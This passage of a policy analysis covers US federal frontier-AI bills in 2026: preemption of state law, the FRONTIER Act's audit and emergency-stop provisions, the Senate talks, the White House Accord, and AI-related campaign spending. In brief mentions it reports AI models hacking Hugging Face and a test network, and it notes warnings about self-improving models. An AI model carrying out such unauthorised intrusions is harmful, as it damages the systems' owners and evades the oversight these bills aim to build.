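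The order also called for draft legislation to preempt state laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The draft was to exempt child safety laws, according to EducationCounsel's *E-Update for December 22, 2025* (2025). The White House published a framework for Congress in March 2026. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had turned against the moratorium the previous summer, released the first legislative text for a national framework. Her bill also covers child protection, platform liability and intellectual property.

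Jung, who works at the think tank TechFreedom, concludes that preemption will require a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The events of 2025 support this, since Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House and still failed twice to enact it.

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill with preemption and eventually persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. According to Bullock, Trahan wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support the bill.

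On June 4, 2026, they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered that day. Much of the draft concerns education, jobs and research. The parts on catastrophic risk would require large developers to do four things:

- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it
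- publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it
- report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to CAISI
- hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI, to check their compliance and judge whether their safety measures are adequate

CAISI would become a partly regulatory agency outside NIST, authorized to receive $100 million a year for 2027 through 2029, ten times what it received in fiscal 2026. State attorneys general could request the incident and audit reports.

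In return, for three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. They could still apply general laws, such as those on fraud, and regulate how people use AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office adds that common-law lawsuits could continue.

The preemption clause quickly drew opposition. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake," Roll Call reported. He said the draft would turn the current floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. His group had already begun advertising against preemption in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the bipartisan effort but told the Washington Examiner that states should continue to lead (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan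 AI regulation bill*).

On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The nearly even split shows that Republican leaders in Washington cannot count on their own party in the states. State legislators have a reason to object whatever they think of AI, because preemption takes power away from them.

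Neither party's leaders clearly supported the draft. Bullock describes its sponsors as relatively junior members who did not appear to have their leaders' backing. House Democrats' AI commission said the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment." The White House wanted preemption but was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

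### Was the June draft worth the price?

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that it would do more harm than good as written. The case for the framework is mostly that the federal government will have to manage any serious national security risks AI soon creates, and it cannot build the necessary expertise in a few days or months. Bullock therefore wants Congress to start building that expertise now, even if the first rules are modest.

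Some critics thought the federal duties would add little because the states already had similar ones. Bullock disagrees, mainly because the draft would let the Commerce Department write detailed rules. The department could set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, so a framework as thin as xAI's might no longer be enough. It could also set standards for auditors. Illinois requires audits, but developers choose and pay their auditors, and Bullock expects auditors to compete for business by going easy on them. A federal licensing system could punish auditors who did that.

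These benefits depend on whether the Commerce Department chooses to use its powers. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns, but argues that a legal framework would still be useful if the administration's views changed. The draft also did not make clear whether a developer had to fix the problems an auditor found.

Bullock mainly objects that the draft would take away much more state law than it replaced. He thinks a fair trade would be "one-to-one", with federal rules on transparency, incidents and audits displacing state rules on those subjects. Some commentators read the draft that way, but Bullock thinks a court probably would not.

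The difficulty is the phrase "specifically regulating," which appears in no existing preemption law. A court could ask only whether a state law names AI development as its subject, but it would more likely ask what the law does in practice. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling certain pork because in practice the ban regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law barred states from doing. By the same reasoning, a court could strike down a state law addressed to companies that offer chatbots if the companies could comply only by changing how they train their models.

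The draft defined development broadly enough to include training, fine-tuning and testing before release. Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly preempt a Texas law that forbids developing AI with the intent to produce child sexual abuse material. The sponsors had promised to preserve the ability of states and parents to protect children (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*). If Bullock is right, the draft did not fully keep that promise and gave child safety groups a reason to fight a bill that was mostly about other risks.

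Bullock worries even more about the state laws that the draft would prevent in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more dangerous, states may pass rules that were politically impossible in 2026. Because Congress passes so few AI laws, accepting the draft might lock in the 2026 rules indefinitely.

The three-year limit partly addresses this, because states could legislate again after it expired unless Congress extended it. The word "indefinitely" therefore seems too strong. But three years is a long time in AI, because the models of 2023 could not do most of what worried Congress in 2026.

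Bullock also criticizes opponents who rejected the whole approach, arguing that without a law the executive branch will improvise. In June 2026, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. A statute could give the government clearer powers and companies a fair process. Carson's objection still has force, because Congress could pass such a statute and still keep state laws. Keeping them would only make the statute less attractive to Republicans.

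### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). It kept the frontier safety provisions and left out the sections on jobs, education and research. Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it.

| Feature | Great American AI Act draft, June | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
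| Who needs an outside judgment on whether safety measures are adequate | The same developers | Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For workers who report violations of federal AI law | None |
| Emergency power to stop a model | None | Commerce Secretary |
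| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | New duties on developers in transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk |
| End of preemption | After three years | No end date |

The new preemption clause is close to the one-to-one trade Bullock had proposed. It preempts state laws only on subjects the federal rules cover, and it expressly protects state laws on child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government purchasing. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as the clause's targets.

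In return for losing the power to write their own rules, states would be able to enforce the national ones. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue developers in federal court for up to $1 million a day.

The largest developers would need continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, who would report at least every six months. The verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could pass with a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one. The assessments would also cover models that a company uses only internally.

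The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. This would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, so the bill would limit the White House as well as the states. The administration had just used export controls against Fable 5 and might not welcome that limit.

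The narrower clause won over several critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, called the bill the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. In the same office's *What They're Saying*, a collection of endorsements that leaves out the bill's opponents, Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction." Bullock still expected that passing it would be difficult. Even though the collection is one-sided, the change in Bullock's verdict within weeks suggests that, for some critics, the scope of preemption mattered more than the principle.

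In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the remaining preemption and to the loss of the whistleblower protections. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did so. *Congress moves at tech pace* makes the same criticism and warns that Congress would replace existing state laws with a federal version that might not survive review.

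The clause is also ambiguous. It bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could still enforce its law if "new" means duties that states add later, but it would lose parts of that law if "new" means any duty beyond the federal ones. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes the clause as a ban on new state laws, but the sponsors write in their summary that it is aimed at existing ones.

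The clause would also take effect as soon as the bill became law. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed the first one, so Illinois could lose its audit rule long before federal assessments began. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready. Those replacements would depend on a new under secretary of commerce, whose office the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The bill also drops the $100 million a year that the June draft included for CAISI.

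One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a markup in September and for new language on containing AI systems, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*. Narrowing the clause had attracted support from outside groups, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no action on the bill after the July referral.

### Anthropic's draft and Trahan's November revision

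In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would not need a license, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue an order first and defend it in court later. The court requirement in Anthropic's bill could keep the government from acting in time in an emergency, but it would also give companies more protection from a hostile administration.

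Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws. The company said the provision's wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, which suggests that even a well-resourced developer found the boundary between state and federal law hard to draft. The leak revived the suspicion that companies support federal rules mainly to avoid state ones.

Trahan took the opposite approach in an updated FRONTIER Act. She released a summary on November 19, about two weeks after Democrats won both chambers, and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revision would make federal duties a minimum, as Carson had wanted, without displacing stronger state laws.

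| Version | What developers would owe | What states would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft, June | Safety frameworks, incident reports and audits | Laws on AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Similar duties in three tiers, plus compliance with emergency orders | Their own rules on transparency, audits and incidents for catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's draft, October | Duties that safety advocates considered weaker | Some laws, with the wording under revision |
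| FRONTIER Act revision, November | Federal evaluations and compliance with orders to block dangerous models | No laws stronger than the federal rules |

The revision removes the left's main objection, but it also removes what Obernolte had sought from the start. The news release describes the bill as Trahan's. If Obernolte and the other two Republican sponsors do not support the revision, the bill will no longer be the bipartisan compromise that drew attention in June.

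### Would the bills pass without this dispute?

The preemption fight does not explain every stalled bill. The Future of AI Innovation Act failed in 2024 because Cruz and a few other Republicans opposed the federal office it would have created. The SAFE and MONITOR proposals leave stronger state laws in place, but they appeared too late in 2026 to know whether that helps them pass. If they also stall in 2027, opposition to the federal duties will look like a larger obstacle than the preemption fight.

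The dispute used up much of the time available in 2026. Obernolte needed months to find a Democratic partner, and the two sponsors then spent seven weeks revising their draft, largely to narrow its preemption of state laws. By the time they introduced the bill, Congress was about to leave for the August recess and the midterm campaign.

The approaching election also gave Democrats who expected to win the House a reason to wait rather than give up state laws in July. In June, Axios had predicted that if Democrats won, their own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the main bill.

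By Greene's count, Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. He has asked for a single federal standard since 2025. It is his clearest demand, and a bill that lets every state go further would not meet it. Republicans may therefore ask for preemption again in 2027, and the narrower clause from July is the most developed text they could offer.

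## Why did the warnings of 2026 not produce a law?

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their companies' products could threaten human existence, and OpenAI asked Congress for binding safety rules. Congress passed none. President Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a law, and the senators who wanted one could not agree on a text.

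### How a shock can open a window

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on interviews with people who worked on federal health and transportation policy to explain why Congress suddenly acts on problems it has long ignored. It argues that three things must come together. Officials must see a problem that government should solve, specialists must already have a workable proposal, and political conditions must favor action, which in Congress usually means that leaders are willing to act. Kingdon called the short period when advocates can bring the three together a policy window.

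A disaster can create a chance to pass a law by drawing attention to a problem, and an election can do so by changing who holds power. The chance is lost when attention moves on, key people leave, nobody has a workable proposal, or officials feel they have already dealt with the problem.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) looks more closely at these shocks, which it calls focusing events. They are sudden and rare, they do harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and the public learns of them at about the same time as policymakers. One of Birkland's cases is the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Congress had failed for more than a decade to pass a broad oil spill law, partly because the House and Senate disagreed about whether to override state liability laws. The tanker ran aground in March 1989, and in August 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which left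 the state laws in place.

That precedent is encouraging for supporters of AI legislation, since preemption has held up their bills too. But the oil spill law took 17 months to pass, and it followed a disaster that nobody could dispute.

According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), the parties in Congress now cooperate most often in response to crises. It cites three laws from the 117th Congress, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. The gun law fits this claim best, because Congress passed it a month after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The other two mainly provided money, which is easier to agree on than new duties for an industry. The examples also leave out proposals that Congress failed to pass after a crisis. After Covid-19, for example, Congress did not create the preparedness fund that President Biden wanted.

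The theory is easy to fit to events afterwards, because when no law passes, some condition nearly always seems to have been missing. It is more useful for asking which conditions were missing in 2026, and whether the lack of any one of them would have been enough to stop a bill.

### Warnings without a disaster

In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Mythos affected Congress, where Lori Trahan cited its hacking abilities as a reason for joining Jay Obernolte's bill. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face.

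The most prominent warning came in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models could lead to human extinction, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026). On September 9, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company was lobbying for mandatory national safety requirements. OpenAI also emailed congressional offices that day to urge them to act.

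These events were weaker than the ones Birkland studied. Mythos showed what a model could do, and Coxon made a prediction. The Hugging Face hack had a real victim, but the victim was another technology company, and nobody died. None of these events required members of Congress who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe to change their minds.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal thought the evidence was already strong enough. In a letter that Solender obtained, they told congressional leaders that recent hacks by AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. They asked for a floor vote on their bill requiring federal testing, which had been in the Commerce Committee for almost a year. Hawley also sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the hack and said that a Homeland Security subcommittee planned to investigate.

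### How the leaders answered

On September 15, Speaker Johnson said AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate," Roll Call reported. He said they could slow down if they wanted to, but a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China. None of the main bipartisan bills would impose a moratorium, although Senator Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Johnson had also signaled that the House would not act on AI before it left for a six-week recess that ran past Election Day.

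President Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over the companies. These arguments don't fit together well, because a hoax would require no guardrails. The claim about existing power is the more serious obstacle to a law, since Trump could still make it if he accepted that the danger was real. It also had some basis, because in June his administration had used export controls to force Anthropic's Fable 5 off the public market.

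Senate Republican leaders were less hostile but not hopeful. Majority Leader John Thune said his bill with Amy Klobuchar took the right approach but wondered whether it would get "any traction." John Barrasso, the majority whip, saw no proposal that would reach a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities. Several senators told Roll Call that their party's policy lunch that day did not cover AI regulation in depth. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, some of which Congress could later put into law.

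Johnson and Trump did not want a statute. Thune did, at least in the form he was negotiating, and as majority leader he could schedule a vote, but the bill was not finished.

### The Senate talks

The talks among Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune were the most serious attempt to pass a law in response to the September warnings. Cruz could schedule the markup and Thune could schedule the floor vote, and most AI bills lack the support of either. The new bill built on one that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023.

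On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators could introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the parties disagreed over how far the bill should go, although it was still the most likely route to a law that year.

The senators were considering a "duty of care," a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could ask developers for proof that they were meeting it, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), which cited a Senate aide and a lobbyist. Such a duty is quicker to write than a full testing program and does not go out of date when models change. But someone has to decide what counts as reasonable, and a Commerce Secretary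 who doubted the danger might never ask for proof. The FRONTIER Act would require regular outside assessments of the largest developers whether or not the Secretary took an interest.

The negotiators also faced opposition from Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, who was not part of the talks. She opposed a light-touch bill, as well as preemption if the federal standard was too weak. Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so the bill needed at least seven more votes to reach 60, and some Democrats would probably have followed her. In October, she published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

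Other senators tried to act without waiting for the talks. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent on September 16 for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterms, and he thought it would probably also be impossible in the lame-duck session between the election and the new Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, there was no timetable for a vote on Kennedy's bill, the Hawley-Blumenthal bill or Sanders' planned ban.

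By September 29, the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. No markup appears to have taken place by early December. After the election, Democrats had little reason to hurry, since Cantwell was in line to chair the committee in January and could start from her own text.

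Congress therefore had plenty of proposals in September, but Cruz and Klobuchar, the best-placed sponsors, had not finished theirs. Hawley and Blumenthal had a finished bill, but the Senate leadership did not support it. The Senate did not act because it had no agreed text. If Cruz and Klobuchar had reached a deal in time, the Senate might have passed it, but it probably would not have become law before the election because the House was leaving and Trump opposed mandatory rules.

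### Do the White House agreements replace a law?

While Congress debated, the administration set up a voluntary system. In June 2026, Trump issued an order on voluntary federal review of frontier models before release. In August, the White House outlined a voluntary security framework to a handful of technology companies but did not publish the details. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to LaCasse.

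The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump, followed on September 29. His administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, 2027.

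A voluntary system can start much sooner than a statutory one. Most duties in the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, while the Accord's auditors are due about three months after the signing. But the companies will hire auditors before the minimum standards exist, and no statute requires them to keep the auditors or act on their findings. A later president, or Trump himself, could also drop the arrangement, just as Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office.

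These agreements probably reduce the pressure for a law. Kingdon observed that a policy window can close because officials believe they have dealt with the problem, and Trump was already arguing that his existing powers were enough. At the press conference where Johnson endorsed self-regulation, he also said that he and Trump were summoning AI executives to the White House. A Republican who wanted to take the warnings seriously without voting against the president's wishes could point to that meeting, and later to the Accord.

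However, the Accord did not cause the Senate standstill, because Everett and Gold had already reported it on the morning of the day the companies signed. The prospect of a White House deal may have made Republicans less eager to compromise, but there is no direct evidence for this. The Accord did not satisfy Democrats either. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE draft and Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act all came after it.

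The agreements could also lead to a statute. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of the testing in his bill informally, and that he wanted to "firm it up" so it would continue. Companies that have hired auditors and built safety teams have less to lose from a law that requires both. The COINS Act put existing executive practice into statute, but Congress has not yet done the same for DNA screening.

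The Accord probably makes a law less urgent for Republicans now but easier to write later. Much will depend on whether the administration publishes the January standards. Publishing them would give Congress a text to copy and a way to see whether companies were complying. If they stay as confidential as the August framework, members will find it hard to judge whether the voluntary system works, and its supporters can keep saying that it does.

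### What changes in January 2027

The midterms changed the prospects for a law more than the September warnings did. According to *Democrats Win Senate Control in a Major Blow to Trump* (Elliott, 2026), Trump will be the first president to face a Congress wholly controlled by the other party since Barack Obama in his last two years in office. Johnson will lose the power to keep AI bills off the House floor, and Republicans will lose control of the Commerce Committee and the Senate agenda.

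The table shows what the new majorities can do if every member votes. The House figures use an NBC News estimate reported in Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | About 259 | None |
| End a filibuster in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass a bill in the Senate after cloture | 51 | 56 | None |
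| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 259 | About 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The gap between ending a filibuster and overriding a veto may be smaller than it looks. The political scientist Sarah Binder told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republican senators might attract a dozen or more, because few senators sit near the ideological center. Twelve would be enough to override a veto in the Senate. But some Republicans who vote for a bill would hesitate to override their own president's veto, and an override in the House would still need about 31 Republicans. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute considered override coalitions most plausible for proposals that return power from the president to Congress. The FRONTIER Act, which would restrict how the president can stop a frontier model, fits that description better than MONITOR, which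 would give the executive branch a licensing power.

The day after the election, Hashim (2026) was optimistic in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expecting Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. Hashim thought that losing would make Republicans more willing to defy Trump, and that AI companies would soften their opposition as they prepared for a possible Democratic president. Hashim also thought Trump might replace the advisers he blamed for the loss and sign a law he would once have rejected.

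Some of this is plausible, but the prediction about Trump is speculative. Trump has repeatedly signaled that he will impede Democrats' agenda, according to Lotz's *The new battle for Congress* (2026). Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs program at George Washington University, told Stevenson that he saw little room for bipartisan legislation and expected investigations, which need no presidential approval, to come first. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath.

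Democrats also have to choose a bill. In June, they were already split between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation (Roll Call, *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress*, 2026). By late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set guardrails quickly, and the debate had grown to include a proposed select committee (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). Schumer's stated priorities for 2027 include protecting consumers from the energy costs of data centers, a popular cause that would take some of the time and attention a bill on catastrophic risk needs.

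A crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters in a report that AsiaOne republished. Hearings and markups early in 2027 could matter even if Trump vetoes the first bill they produce, because Congress would have an agreed text ready if that crisis came. Congress had no such text in September 2026.

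## Who pushes for these bills, and who pushes against them?

A federal law on catastrophic AI risk would give nearly everyone a little protection and impose most of its costs on a few companies. Political scientists have argued since the 1960s that bills like this struggle because the people they would benefit seldom organize. That argument fits much of the record on AI, but it fits the 2026 elections less well, because groups that wanted stricter rules reported spending more than groups that wanted lighter ones.

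### Why the beneficiaries rarely organize

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups often fail to lobby for laws that would benefit them. Suppose an AI testing law would be worth $100 to each of 260 million American adults, or $26 billion in total. Giving $50 to a group that lobbies for the law would be worth it financially for one of them only if the gift raised the law's chance of passing by at least 50 percentage points, which no $50 gift can do. That person would also get the law's protection without giving anything. But a developer that expects the law to cost it $500 million can justify spending $5 million to lower the law's chance of passing by a single percentage point.

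Olson thought some groups could overcome this problem. Members of a small group notice when one of them doesn't contribute. A large group can offer its members benefits that outsiders don't get, as unions and professional associations do. Occasionally one member has so much at stake that it pays for the whole effort.

Catastrophic risk makes organizing even harder, because if a law prevents a disaster, the people it saved will never know.

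In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their benefits and costs fall on a few people or on many. The examples in the table come from earlier parts of the record on AI and biosecurity.

| Who benefits | Who pays | Wilson's name for the politics | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few | A few | Interest-group | GAIN AI Act, which set chip buyers against Nvidia |
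| A few | Many | Client | Local projects funded through NIST |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian | President Biden's pandemic preparedness fund |
| Many | A few | Entrepreneurial | Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill |

Wilson thought bills in the last row could still pass when a skilled advocate, whom he called an entrepreneur, uses a scandal or crisis to win public attention and make opposition embarrassing. The car safety law of 1966 is a classic case. Ralph Nader had already published a book on dangerous cars when news broke that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. The company's president apologized to Senator Ribicoff's subcommittee in March, and the law was in force by September.

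AI has several would-be policy entrepreneurs, including Hawley and Blumenthal, but no scandal of that kind. The Hugging Face hack was hard to turn into a story about a corporation mistreating ordinary people.

### Companies on both sides

OpenSecrets, which compiles federal lobbying records, counted 648 companies that lobbied on AI in 2024, up from 458 in 2023. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, nearly seven times as much as the year before. Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. Both spent far less than Meta, which spent roughly $24 million that year on all its issues. The disclosures don't show how much of the money went toward bills on catastrophic risk.

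Some of this pressure has worked. Nvidia lobbied against the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators dropped it in 2025. Utah, California, New York and Colorado all scaled back some of their new AI rules after industry objections, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. Hawley called his own testing bill "pretty modest" in the same article, yet it had been in committee for months.

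Developers support some rules. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the 2024 bill that would have put what is now CAISI into law, but that bill would have required almost nothing of them. OpenAI went further in September 2026 and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements. But by then, its president, Greg Brockman, was one of the largest donors to a campaign network that favors light regulation. Anthropic paid for much of the opposing network, then circulated a bill that safety advocates considered weak.

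A company can fear its own technology and also want rules that suit it without contradicting itself. Federal rules might replace stricter state ones, burden smaller competitors or offer some legal protection. General support for "regulation" is therefore weak evidence of a company's motives. Support for a specific clause that could seriously hurt its business, such as a government power to stop a release, is stronger evidence.

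Olson's theory also explains how groups block laws better than how they pass them. Companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws had money, lobbyists and the president on their side, but they failed twice in 2025. A bill can stall at many points, which protects the status quo. For now, that means federal law neither imposes duties on frontier developers nor preempts state AI laws.

### What the campaign money bought

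A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Three sets of AI super PACs were active in 2026. The table draws on *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the politics of AI.

| Network | Main donors | Aim | Competitive general election races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | One light federal standard that overrides state laws | Lost all three it entered |
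| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Gage counts $72.3 million in reported spending by AI super PACs, of which $44.4 million, or 61%, came from groups that favor stricter rules. By Olson's theory, the industry side should have spent far more than those groups. One explanation, which Olson allows as an exception, is that a single company, Anthropic, had enough at stake to fund much of the effort for stricter rules.

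The reported figures may also leave out a lot. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarizing The Intercept's analysis of election filings, reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. In the South Carolina Senate race, Gage found $3.2 million of the network's spending in official records but $4.8 million in press reports. Another tracker puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

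The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary for a New York City House seat in which Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, was running. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. The Intercept's count is slightly lower, and by that count spending on Bores made up 42% of the two networks' primary spending. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

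Leading the Future showed state legislators that writing an AI law could bring millions of dollars in attack ads. But the winner of the race didn't oppose such laws, and Bores told The Intercept that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue."

Bot Mutiny reports that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Cryptocurrency groups use a similar approach. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes them as spreading small sums across races their candidates will win anyway. This rewards friendly members and produces an impressive win rate. White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that losses in visible races reduce that leverage.

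The AI industry's most visible loss was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future backed the Republican senator Darline Graham. The Democrat Annie Andrews won after calling her "Data Center Darline." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future still ended the cycle with just over $20 million, according to Stan, and says it is preparing for 2028.

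Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so almost any group that backed Democrats or opposed Republicans did well. The results therefore don't show that voters supported AI safety. Party alone predicts eight of the nine general election results Gage lists for Public First, since all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. The other two groups' perfect record has the same problem, since nine of their ten targets were Republicans. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

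Money may also have changed who writes the bills. One of the Democrats Public First supported, Scott Wiener, wrote California's frontier AI law as a state senator and will join the House in January.

### The safety groups

The advocacy groups that work on catastrophic risk are young. The Center for AI Policy, founded in 2023, lobbied Congress for strict rules and drafted a model bill that would have required developers to get permits for the most dangerous systems. It closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise enough money. Wealthy people and foundations had funded AI safety research for years by then, but few were paying for direct lobbying in Congress.

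Americans for Responsible Innovation is now among the most active groups in Washington. Brad Carson, who runs it, also helps lead Public First, so he can advise members of Congress on policy and also speak for a network with tens of millions of dollars to spend on campaigns. Encode began as a youth organization and works in state capitals as well as Congress. ControlAI, which started in London, campaigns against the development of superintelligence. By late 2025 it had persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians to endorse binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

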